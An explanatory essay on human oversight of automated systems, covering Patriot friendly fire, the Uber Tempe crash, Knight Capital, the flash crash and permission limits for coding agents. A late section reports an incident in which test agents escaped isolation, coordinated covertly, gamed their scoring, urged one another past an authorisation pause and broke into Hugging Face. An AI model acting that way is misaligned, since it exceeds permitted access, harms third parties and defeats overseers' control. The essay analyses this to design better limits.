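Friendly fire was still a problem in 2026. In March, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es, and all six crew members survived. It is unclear which weapon hit the jets. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* cites early findings that point to a Kuwaiti fighter, but President Trump said Patriot missiles shot them down, according to MEAWW's *Trump reveals US Patriot missiles downed 3 American F-15 jets over Kuwait*. Toropin's (2026) *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle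 East* reports that an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4. Neither case can yet show whether supervision of automatic weapons has improved since 2003.

The Army has been developing a network that would reduce the isolation of Patriot batteries by connecting them to other sensors and missile systems. This should give crews more evidence about each target, but it will also give them more to supervise.

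### A safety driver in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver behind the wheel could take over at any time but, like the missile crews, failed to stop the machine. The main official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

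Smart Cities Dive summarises the agency's timeline, and *Blind Spot* adds details of the last 1.5 seconds:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detected the woman but kept changing its classification of her, so it couldn't predict her path. |
| 1.5 | It planned to steer around her as if she were standing still. |
| 1.2 | It recognised that a collision was imminent. |
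| 0.2 | It alerted the driver that the car was slowing down. |

The alert came too late for anyone, since 0.2 seconds is less than the average person needs just to press a button.

The car could have done much more in the last 1.2 seconds, but Uber's developers had turned off its emergency braking and steering because those systems behaved erratically. The emergency braking fitted by Volvo, which built the car, was also off while Uber's computer was driving. The car was travelling at 40 miles per hour. If it had immediately started slowing by 7 metres per second every second, it would have hit the woman at about 10 miles per hour.

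An attentive driver might have prevented the crash without any alert. A car at that speed needs about 23 metres to stop, which it would cover in 1.3 seconds without braking. Adding the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds gives about 4 seconds, less than the 5.6 seconds between the sensors first detecting the woman and the crash. But it was dark, and a person might not have noticed her as early as the sensors did. Even a driver who saw her might have waited to see whether the car would brake, because the driver had no way to know that the system had made an error.

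Fortune (2019) reports that the driver was watching a video on a phone. She had been driving for only about 19 minutes, so long hours at the wheel don't explain her inattention. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but Uber had also made a lapse more dangerous by cutting the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash. Its self-driving unit also had no separate safety division.

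### The ironies of automation

The Patriot crews and the Tempe driver had similar jobs, and such jobs have problems beyond the loss of practice that Mitchell and colleagues warn about. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automating an industrial process may expand rather than eliminate the problems with its human operators. *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) defines an irony in this sense as a solution that makes a problem worse.

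Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they don't know how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. Patriot's software dealt with clear cases, and the crew had to recognise when an apparent missile was really an aircraft.

Another problem is that a company or an army installs a computer because it decides faster and uses more information than a person can, then asks a person to make sure its decisions are right. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) calls this the "Catch-22" of supervisory control. An operator who could check every decision in time could have made the decisions without the computer.

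The loss of practice makes both problems worse. Operators of a more reliable machine have fewer chances to learn how it fails, so they may need more training than operators of a less reliable one. The extra training is hard to justify to a manager who bought the machine to save on staff and training.

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields and found that these problems remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. *AI and the ironies of automation* argues that they also affect people who supervise AI agents. A user who watches an agent write code, for example, has to understand the code well enough to know when to interrupt.

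### Designing a handoff

A handoff between a machine and a person can fail even if the person has a working stop button, so designers have to decide what the person can change, what each command does and what happens if nobody responds.

#### Where people can intervene

Hawley criticises Patriot's automatic mode for being mostly all or nothing. It had few "decision leverage points", places where a crew could influence an engagement without taking over the whole engagement process. A better design might let the crew hold fire on one doubtful target while the system continued to engage others. It might also alert the crew when a supposed missile begins to fly like an aircraft. Commanders tried to create a leverage point in 2003 by putting the launchers on standby, but this held back every launcher at once, and taking them off standby could start an engagement.

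It also helps to give operators a coherent job. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) warns that people who get only the tasks left over from automation may not clearly understand how the system works. A Patriot crew could, for example, identify aircraft throughout its shift, so that it already knows which friendly planes are nearby when the system reports a missile. A computer might do such tasks more efficiently, but the paper cites research that recommends keeping people involved even if the system then performs worse than full automation could in theory.

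#### What a command does

A command should have the same effect in every mode, or the system should display the effect before carrying it out. "Prepare launchers and hold fire" would have expressed what the tactical director meant. The system could then have required a separate command to fire. Similarly, if a programmer tells a coding agent to "get the new version ready", an agent with permission to publish might release it to customers when the programmer only wanted to test it.

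#### What happens if nobody responds

In Tempe, Uber's system relied on the driver to act in an emergency but didn't brake hard while waiting for her. A car can usually slow down while it waits for a person, and a coding agent can usually pause before an irreversible step. Missile defence has no safe default, because holding fire may let a missile through and firing may destroy an aircraft. Designers have to decide before the crew is under attack which mistake is more acceptable for each type of target.

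#### Who supervises

Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers. The 15 operators averaged 2.9 years' experience with the system, and the 8 trainers averaged 13. The soldiers ranked eight problems by how much harm each could do to a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works had the highest average, 6.9. Losing track of the system's current mode, which Hawley says contributed to the loss of the F/A-18, averaged 4.3.

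Automation bias scored only 3.0, although investigators had blamed it for the shootdowns of 2003. The Army's specialist technicians worried about it more than other soldiers did, and Drzymala and colleagues suspect that people who know the system better see the danger more clearly. The groups were too small for a proper comparison, and a ranking of opinions doesn't measure performance. If Drzymala and colleagues are right, though, the least experienced operators are the least likely to notice that they trust the machine too much.

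The obvious remedy is to keep people in the job longer. Hawley complains that the Army moves soldiers out of these positions before they become truly proficient. An employer who wants experienced supervisors may therefore have to change its promotion system as well as its training.

#### Drills with surprises

Crews can score well in ordinary drills without checking their targets. If a real missile appears in each of 50 drills, a crew that always lets the system fire gets a perfect score. If 10 of those drills contain a friendly aircraft or a false target instead, the same crew wrongly lets the system fire 10 times and scores 80%. The instructor can then tell it apart from a crew that checks its targets.

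The crew shouldn't know which drills contain a surprise, or it will check more carefully than it would on a real shift. Instructors also have to count the missiles that the crew fails to stop. Otherwise, a crew could get a good score by holding fire whenever in doubt, which would be disastrous in an actual attack.

The surprises also have to vary. If every false target looks like the Tornado, crews may learn to recognise that one case and still miss others. Hawley's reports from later Patriot tests suggest this is a real danger, since crews did worst in situations they had neither seen nor trained for.

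## Setting rules and limits in advance

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had at most a minute to decide. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was too broad, and the crew couldn't narrow it with a supposed missile approaching. The people who wrote the definition were under no such time pressure. Policy-level oversight depends on getting such decisions right in advance, when people have time to think and disagree.

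### What people have to decide

A complete policy answers six questions. The table gives an example for each of three machines, with invented numbers:

| | Trading program | Ship's air defence | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may it do? | Buy and sell 200 listed shares | Fire at objects that fly like anti-ship missiles | Edit files and run tests |
| How much? | $50,000 per order, $2 million in total | 2 interceptors per target, 8 in total | 500 commands per task |
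| Where? | On two exchanges | Within 20 km, to the north and east | In a test copy of one project |
| For how long? | 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. | While the ship is in the strait | 2 hours per task |
| When must it ask a person? | For any larger order | If the object is in a civilian flight corridor | Before deleting data or writing to outsiders |
| When does the permission expire? | At the end of the day | At the end of the officer's watch | At the end of the week |

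The last question, when the permission expires, differs from the question of how long each task may run. The coding agent may work for two hours on each task all week, but its owner must review and renew the policy on Monday. Without an expiry date, a permission that made sense for one job can remain in force for years.

To enforce a limit on quantity, the software has to count both what the machine has done and what it has already set in motion. A trading system should send an order only if

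P + O + q ≤ L

where P is the size of the current position, O is the value of orders that exchanges have received but not yet executed, q is the value of the new order and L is the limit. Suppose the limit is $2 million, the program holds $1.2 million of shares, and orders for another $500,000 are waiting. A new order for $400,000 would bring the total to $2.1 million, so the system should refuse it. A system that ignored the waiting orders would get $1.6 million and send it.

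### Three policies in practice

US brokers that trade directly on an exchange, for themselves or for customers, must have limits of this kind. The SEC adopted this requirement, Rule 15c3-5 or the *market access rule*, in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires controls that block orders above preset credit or capital thresholds, both for each customer and for the broker as a whole. Where appropriate, brokers must also set finer thresholds, such as one for each security. Other controls must catch duplicate orders and orders with an implausible price or size.

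The rule lets each broker set its own limits, because a limit that is sensible for a large bank could bankrupt a small firm. But it makes senior people responsible for those limits. The broker has to review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive has to certify that they comply with the rule.

On a warship, the preset conditions for firing are part of the *engagement doctrine*, which officers load into the combat system before a threat appears. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the 20 km in the table in 67 seconds, so a crew that needed 50 to 100 seconds to prepare a launch, as in the Patriot timeline, might finish too late. A computer can compare the object's speed, height and course with the doctrine almost instantly, but nobody rechecks an aircraft that happens to meet the conditions. The conditions also have to change as the ship moves, since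 a sector that contains only open sea today may include an airport's approach path tomorrow. If the doctrine expires at the end of each watch, the next officer has to read it before accepting it.

Claude Code has a similar policy in its automatic mode. Users can list commands that it may always run. Some actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination, are prohibited, and an organisation can add its own prohibitions. To take a prohibited action, a user has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally. Anthropic also set the software to go back to asking for approval after it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session. Counting blocked actions can alert the user to an agent that keeps trying forbidden things, even though the software stopped every attempt.

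*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes putting the whole policy in one file, separate from the agents. The file lists the agents, their tools and data, and the points where they have to wait for a person. It also defines a "behavioral envelope", which limits what the agents may do and how they may change the application, for example by adding another agent. Separate software enforces the envelope, so it doesn't rely on the agents to restrain themselves. Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype with some of these mechanisms, which shows that programmers can enforce an envelope but not that people will choose the right one.

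### Advance directives for weapons

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive" before they deploy an autonomous weapon, choosing its permitted future actions with expert advice and without time pressure. Devitt models this on the advance care directive in medicine, in which a patient records which treatments to give or withhold if the patient later becomes unable to decide.

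Devitt argues that soldiers can learn to make some ethical decisions faster through practice, as they do when they rehearse giving first aid under fire, but that practice cannot speed up careful deliberation. If a weapon has to act within seconds, people must therefore deliberate beforehand.

Commanders would prepare by working with the system during its development, in exercises and in trials. They would also watch simulations at a speed people can follow. Simulations of a fast system, such as an automatic defence against cyberattacks, would run in slow motion. Slowing a 10-second attack by a factor of 60 would give commanders 10 minutes to examine the system's choices. Simulations of an underwater vessel that spends weeks on uneventful surveillance would run faster than real time. For a swarm of robots, commanders would study the results of many simulated missions with different risks.

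Simulation could give a commander a much better understanding of a weapon than a 15-second veto does. A commander who sees the simulated weapon almost fire on an airliner can tighten the conditions for firing and run the simulation again.

The medical comparison has a weakness, though. A disease doesn't read the patient's directive, but an enemy can learn a weapon's conditions and exploit them. If a ship's system must ask a person before firing into a civilian flight corridor, an enemy has a reason to send missiles along it. Simulations also include only situations that somebody thought to simulate. Devitt offers a method rather than a tested system, and leaves the specific limits to the people who write each directive. (Whether advance authorisation is morally or legally sufficient is a separate dispute.)

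### Knight Capital

The failure of the trading firm Knight Capital on August 1, 2012 is an unusually well-documented case of a limit that didn't work. Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC order that settled the agency's case against the firm.

Knight used an automatic router to fill customers' orders. If a customer wanted 10,000 shares, the router could send many smaller orders to different exchanges until it had bought them all. One of the router's functions, Power Peg, counted the shares bought for each customer and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software without testing Power Peg again. If anything had switched Power Peg on after that, it would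 have kept sending orders indefinitely.

In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors, which was due to start on August 1. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and Knight didn't require a second person to check the work. An order with the marker would start the new code on those seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

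At 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began emailing staff about an error labeled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages when they arrived.

Once the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders for customers who had already received all the shares they wanted. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete but didn't send that information to the router. The unwanted shares went into an account for trades that Knight's software could not match to a customer's order.

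Senior staff saw a large position building up in this account when the market opened, but their monitoring program couldn't block orders and gave no automatic warnings. It didn't display the account's limit, so only someone who already knew the limit could tell that the account had exceeded it. In heavy trading the program also fell behind and gave inaccurate figures. The account collected positions from several sources, which made it hard to find the one at fault.

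Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, and orders with the marker began activating it there too.

Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. By then, the router had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades involving 397 million shares. Knight held a net $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks. It had also sold $3.15 billion of shares in 74 other stocks without owning them, and would have to buy them back. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions. The trades also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% during those 45 minutes, and Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

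### What a working limit would have done

The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a working limit would have blocked further orders after about 0.8 seconds and roughly 1,200 trades. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions. A 7% loss on $2 million would be about $140,000, and the actual loss would probably have been smaller because a small position moves prices less.

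No person could have enforced this limit by hand. Even someone who stopped the router within 2.72 seconds, the average time a driver needs to take over a car, would have let the position grow to about $6.7 million.

The positions almost certainly didn't grow at the average rate throughout, because the failed repair activated Power Peg on more servers. Suppose one server ran Power Peg for the first 30 minutes and all eight ran it for the last 15, each adding to the positions at the same rate. The positions would then have grown by $0.74 million a second at first and by $5.9 million a second after the repair. Even at the slower rate, the account would have reached its limit in 2.7 seconds, which is far too little time for a person to find the cause.

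The $6.65 billion counts only the net position left in each stock at the end. It leaves out any shares the router bought and then sold again, so the average may understate how fast the router traded. The account could also have reached its limit sooner if it already held positions from other sources.

A limit can also stop legitimate business. Knight's router handled at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares, so blocking every order because of one account would have left many customers waiting. That would still have cost Knight much less than letting the orders through, but a firm that expects frequent false alarms may be tempted to raise its limits or turn them off.

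A better check, as the SEC pointed out, would have compared the router's orders with the customer orders it was filling. If a customer wants 10,000 shares and the router has already bought 10,000, any further order must be wrong. This check doesn't require anyone to guess in advance how large a position is suspicious.

### Limits that exist only on paper

Knight had the technology to enforce a limit. One of its trading groups used strategies that shut down automatically when their results passed a set threshold. Its compliance department had assessed the firm under the new rule in 2011 and concluded that its controls were adequate. But the department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

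The chief executive's certificate had a similar gap. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the market access rule, when it should have stated that the controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive hadn't noticed. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty to settle the case, the SEC's first under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

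People can easily mistake an instruction to an AI agent for an enforced limit. If a user writes "spend no more than $100" in an agent's instructions, the agent may follow them, misunderstand them or lose track of them during a long task. A payment card with a $100 limit caps spending even if the agent ignores the instructions. The user can check that a limit is enforced by attempting a $101 payment, which should fail.

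### Limits that are too broad

An enforced limit can still be too high to be useful. Suppose a trading firm never needs a position above $3 million but sets its limit at $50 million to avoid interruptions. If a faulty program built up positions and lost money at Knight's average rates, it would run for 20 seconds and lose about $3.5 million before reaching the limit.

FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists problems that its examiners found at brokers, including limits that were unreasonable for the firm's business and inadequate procedures for temporary changes to limits. For example, a trader might get a higher limit for one unusually large order and still have it months later because nobody changed it back. An automatic expiry would prevent this.

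Users of AI agents often grant very broad permissions. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Five percent allowed every command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send data to a stranger. If these percentages refer to all active users, as the total suggests, about 97% of the people who wrote a rule allowed almost anything. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

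Users probably allow Python as a whole, rather than a single script, to avoid a new request for each script. Anthropic's automatic mode now ignores rules broad enough to allow any program, but they apply again when the user leaves that mode.

Narrow permissions can combine into a broad one. For example, an agent allowed to edit files in a test folder and run the tests could write a test that deletes a database, then run it. Limiting what a program can reach is more reliable than listing approved commands. If the test computer has no connection to the live database, no test run there can delete it.

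### Cases that nobody foresaw

People usually write limits with a particular danger in mind, often one that has just caused a loss. In October 2011, less than a year before its router failed, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used data from a weekend test to set its prices on Monday morning. Knight changed that system and added the test data to a checklist, but it did not consider whether other systems could send wrong orders for other reasons. The SEC criticised it for preventing only "the exact problem at hand".

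The router's orders had one limit, a cap on prices. If a customer wanted to buy a share when the best offer was $20, the router could pay at most 9.5% more, or $21.90. This protected customers from paying far too much for a share, but it didn't stop Knight from buying millions of shares at ordinary prices. The cap also didn't apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 orders. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* findings from 2025 describe a similar gap at brokers whose price controls left out some orders for the closing auction.

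A policy needs a default for actions that no rule mentions. A machine given a list of prohibitions may take any unlisted action, including ones that should have been forbidden, whereas a machine given a list of permissions has to stop or ask. Stopping or asking is safer but sends more requests to people. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and its permissions cover 95% of them, somebody has to answer 50 requests a day. Covering 99% reduces this to 10, but the additional permissions may be the broad ones that cause trouble.

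Even a list of permissions can fail if a machine finds a new use for something on it. This happened at the AI company OpenAI in 2026, when agents sent each other messages through a service meant for installing software.

### Limits on each agent but not on the group

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can break into software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without the internet. The agents could use a shared service to install software packages, and some discovered that they could leave messages there for others. They also found ways to reach the internet through it. Hundreds of agents then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

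OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part.

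Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring software would check their methods, which OpenAI's version didn't do. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

Together, the agents did things that limits on a single agent would normally prevent. Each agent had a limited budget for its task, but its notes stayed on the board after it stopped, so others could continue its work. Some agents with little budget left ran experiments to help the others, even though this was likely to ruin their own task. Agents also gave each other orders. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that paused because it recognised that an action on Hugging Face's system was unauthorised. Another agent then told it to go ahead and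 set a six-minute deadline. A rule that an agent must wait for permission therefore needs to specify that the permission must come from a person.

People took much longer to understand what was happening. The following dates combine OpenAI's timeline with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents. |
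| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the board and some agents reaching the internet. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the board but let the test continue. |
| July 5 | After an outage, the security team starts repairs that also erase the board. |
| July 8 | Agents create a new board. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| July 19 | Another alert leads to a full investigation. |
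| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in. |

OpenAI discovered how serious the problem was 69 days after the first message and nine days after the break-in began. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on July 16. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

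A single message was enough to prove that the agents were no longer isolated, so nobody had to read all 70,000 messages and files. At 20 seconds each, that would have taken one person 389 hours, or almost ten working weeks. On June 27, staff had this evidence, but no rule required them to stop the test. According to OpenAI, the people who handled the July 5 incident didn't know how significant the messages were, although another team had seen some of them in May. A limit of zero messages between agents would have been easy to interpret, but somebody would also have needed the duty to act on the first message.

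The investigators' evidence is strong on what the agents did but weaker on OpenAI's response. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, but relied heavily on AI tools to analyse them, and warned that the tools were often unreliable. Their study mostly covered July 7 to 13. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or verify the company's report, which is the source for the dates when its staff noticed the problem.

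Isolating agents is one way to control a group, but agents that have to share money or data need limits on their combined actions. Suppose a company has 50 customer-service agents, each of which may refund up to $500 a day. Together they could refund $25,000 a day. If the company can afford only $5,000, it could reduce each agent's limit to $100, but then an agent couldn't refund a $300 purchase even if the others refunded nothing that day. A shared daily limit of $5,000 would allow that refund and still cap the total.

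The software has to reserve money from this total before an agent spends it. If $400 remains and two agents check the total at the same moment, each may issue a $300 refund, and together they exceed the limit by $200. Brokers face a similar problem. FINRA criticised firms that relied on separate control systems without considering their combined effect, for instance by failing to assess excessive messages across different connections to a market.

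A shared limit is possible only if one organisation can see and block every action that counts toward it. Reid and colleagues distinguish between agents that belong to one organisation, agents that several organisations run under agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. If 100 companies each let an agent buy up to $1 million of the same scarce component, the agents could together order $100 million worth and drive up the price, even though every company stayed within its own limit. No single company could prevent this by changing its own policy. Stock exchanges can pause trading for everyone when prices move too far, but no equivalent authority can pause agents on the open internet.

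## Stopping automatically when conditions turn abnormal

An exchange's pause in trading, which traders call a circuit breaker, is an *automatic stop*, a mechanism that halts a system without human action when a preset condition occurs. A circuit breaker reacts to events in the whole market, whoever caused them, whereas Knight Capital needed a limit that would block its own orders.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 allows a rough comparison between the futures market, which had a working automatic stop, and the stock market, which had only a patchwork of such stops.

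### The flash crash

The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). One contract was worth about $55,000 that day. Investors who own many shares often sell E-minis as insurance, because they make money on the futures if share prices fall.

MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of the joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

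At 2:32, a mutual-fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis worth $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. For an earlier sale of this kind, the company had combined manual trading with programs that factored in price, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

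Trading volume can rise without any new buyers, so it is an unreliable guide to how much a program can safely sell, even though a busy market can usually absorb more. In the last 15 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly by passing the same ones back and forth, and ended up with only about 200 more than before. At 9% of volume, this trading alone would have added about 2,430 contracts to the program's sales target.

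| Time in New York | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling. |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3%. Other traders buy it and sell shares at the same time, so the fall spreads to the stock market. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | The E-mini falls another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | CME's software pauses E-mini trading. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price starts to recover. |
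| 2:47:54 | Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, trade at one cent. |
| 2:51 | The program finishes selling. |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices. |

The selling program ran for 13 minutes and sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, so people had time to stop it. A price limit could also have stopped it. For example, a rule to stop selling after a 2% fall would have taken effect before 2:45.

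Nobody could have stopped the end of the fall by hand. In *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (2010), CME Group's then chief executive told regulators that the E-mini dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. The last 6 points took 5 milliseconds, about a fortieth of the time a person needs to press a button.

### How the futures pause works

*Stop orders* caused those last 6 points of the fall. A stop order is an instruction to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and investors use it to limit their losses. But each sale can push the price down to the level of the next stop order. In Donohue's account, a stop order for 150 contracts at 1,062 drove the price down to 1,060.25. This set off more stop orders, which took the price to 1,059. Another order for 150 contracts at that level took it to 1,056, and there were further stop orders below that.

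CME's Stop Logic software checks for such chains. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the software pauses trading if stop orders would move the price by more than a preset amount, which was 6 points, or about half a percent, for the E-mini. For the next five seconds, traders can submit, change or cancel orders, but the exchange doesn't execute any. Trading then resumes with an auction, as at the start of a trading day.

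An auction of this kind typically chooses the price at which the most contracts can trade. With invented numbers:

| Price | Contracts buyers would take | Contracts sellers would supply | Contracts that could trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,056 | 1,500 | 800 | 800 |
| 1,057 | 900 | 1,200 | 900 |
| 1,058 | 400 | 1,500 | 400 |

The market would reopen at 1,057. In continuous trading, a large sell order uses up whatever buy orders are there at that instant. The pause lets buy orders collect before trading resumes, so a gap of a few milliseconds between buyers matters much less.

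On 6 May, the E-mini reopened at 1,056.75, slightly above its low, and rose more than 40 points in three minutes. The regulators' staff said the pause had relieved some of the selling pressure and attracted buyers.

The timing fits, but doesn't prove the pause caused the recovery. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, found that reports of trades in a large fund that follows the S&P 500 arrived later and later during the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began labeling them late, and prices started to recover at about the same time. Traders may have returned because they could again tell which prices were out of date. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and add that the pause may have been necessary for the data to recover.

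### Why shares kept falling

The stock market had no equivalent of Stop Logic, but many trading firms had their own automatic pauses, which shut down their programs when prices moved too far. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, how much the firm had lost and whether exchanges might cancel its trades. Some firms resumed trading with worse prices or smaller orders, and a significant number withdrew completely.

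Each firm had a good reason to stop, but together they removed the buyers that the market needed. With no other buyers left, some sell orders were filled at *stub quotes*, offers to buy at prices as low as a cent, which market makers post to meet a formal duty to quote a price. But more than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

Donohue also blames a lack of coordination between exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange had a rule that slowed automatic trading in a share after a sharp price move, but other exchanges did not have to follow it, so orders went to them. Procter & Gamble's share price reached its low 83 seconds after the New York exchange slowed trading in it, and Accenture's 104 seconds after. Donohue gives 3M as a third example, but by his own figures its low came almost five minutes before the exchange slowed trading.

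### What caused the crash

The official report attributes the fall in prices to a combination of nervous markets, the selling program and the reactions of fast traders. CME Group (2010) replied that the fund company made less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and more than half of its own sales while prices were rising again.

Both accounts can be correct, because a seller's share of the volume is a poor measure of its effect. High-frequency traders bought and sold huge numbers of contracts but kept very few. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while those who were adding to theirs bought about 50,000. The program sold 35,000 contracts, more than the difference between the two. Still, investors had made two sales of at least this size in the previous 12 months, so size alone can't explain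 the crash.

Kirilenko and colleagues studied more than 15,000 accounts and found that the 16 most active high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern as prices fell. These traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts, and prices fell further. The study isn't fully independent of the official report, because the report drew on an early version of it and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC.

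In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by *spoofing*, or placing orders he meant to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program kept large sell orders a few steps above the best price, where they made the market look weak but rarely traded. These orders made up 20–29% of all sell orders before he cancelled them at 2:40 New York time. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders.

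That admission doesn't establish that Sarao caused the crash, and Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that he did, because they found almost no relationship between orders that far from the current price and later price movements. They can't rule out that some trading programs reacted to his orders. On this evidence, the selling program in a weak market is the better explanation, and Sarao's part was probably small.

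CME staff also reviewed the event afterward, examining an hour with more than 3 million system messages. Donohue told regulators in June 2010 that the staff had found no evidence of improper or illegal activity, and CME's chief operating officer repeated this a year later (Durkin, in *Flash Crash Conference*). After Sarao's arrest, CME Group (2015) still held that the futures market had not caused the crash, but offered to look at any new information.

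Stop Logic, by contrast, responded to a chain of stop orders. It would have done the same whether a fund, a spoofer or a software fault had started the fall, so no one needed to know the cause.

### The rules for shares today

In June 2010, US exchanges began a trial in which trading in a share stopped on every exchange for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. The trial first covered the companies in the S&P 500. A trade at a very bad price could still happen, because the pause began only after the trade that triggered it.

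The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) describes the replacement, called *limit up-limit down*, which prevents trades outside a price band. For many large companies, the band extends 5% above and below the average price over the last five minutes. If a share has averaged $40, it can trade between $38 and $42.

The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes a 15-second waiting period that begins when the lowest offer to sell is at the lower limit of the price band, or the highest offer to buy is at the upper one. If someone accepts the offer or its owner cancels it during that time, trading continues. Otherwise, trading in the share stops for five minutes. The wait may therefore keep a single mistaken order from causing a pause, but trading still stops when there is a real shortage of buyers.

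Exchanges now want to trade through the night, when there are fewer orders and a sudden fall is more likely. FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading* describes a proposal for each share's main exchange to calculate price bands for trading between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. The SEC approved the plan in 2026. In its first phase, the exchanges will collect data on overnight trading to design better protections for the second.

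A separate circuit breaker covers the whole stock market. In 2010 its thresholds were falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow Jones index. The Dow fell by almost 10% on 6 May, but even a slightly larger fall wouldn't have stopped trading because, as Donohue notes, the 20% threshold applied at that time of day.

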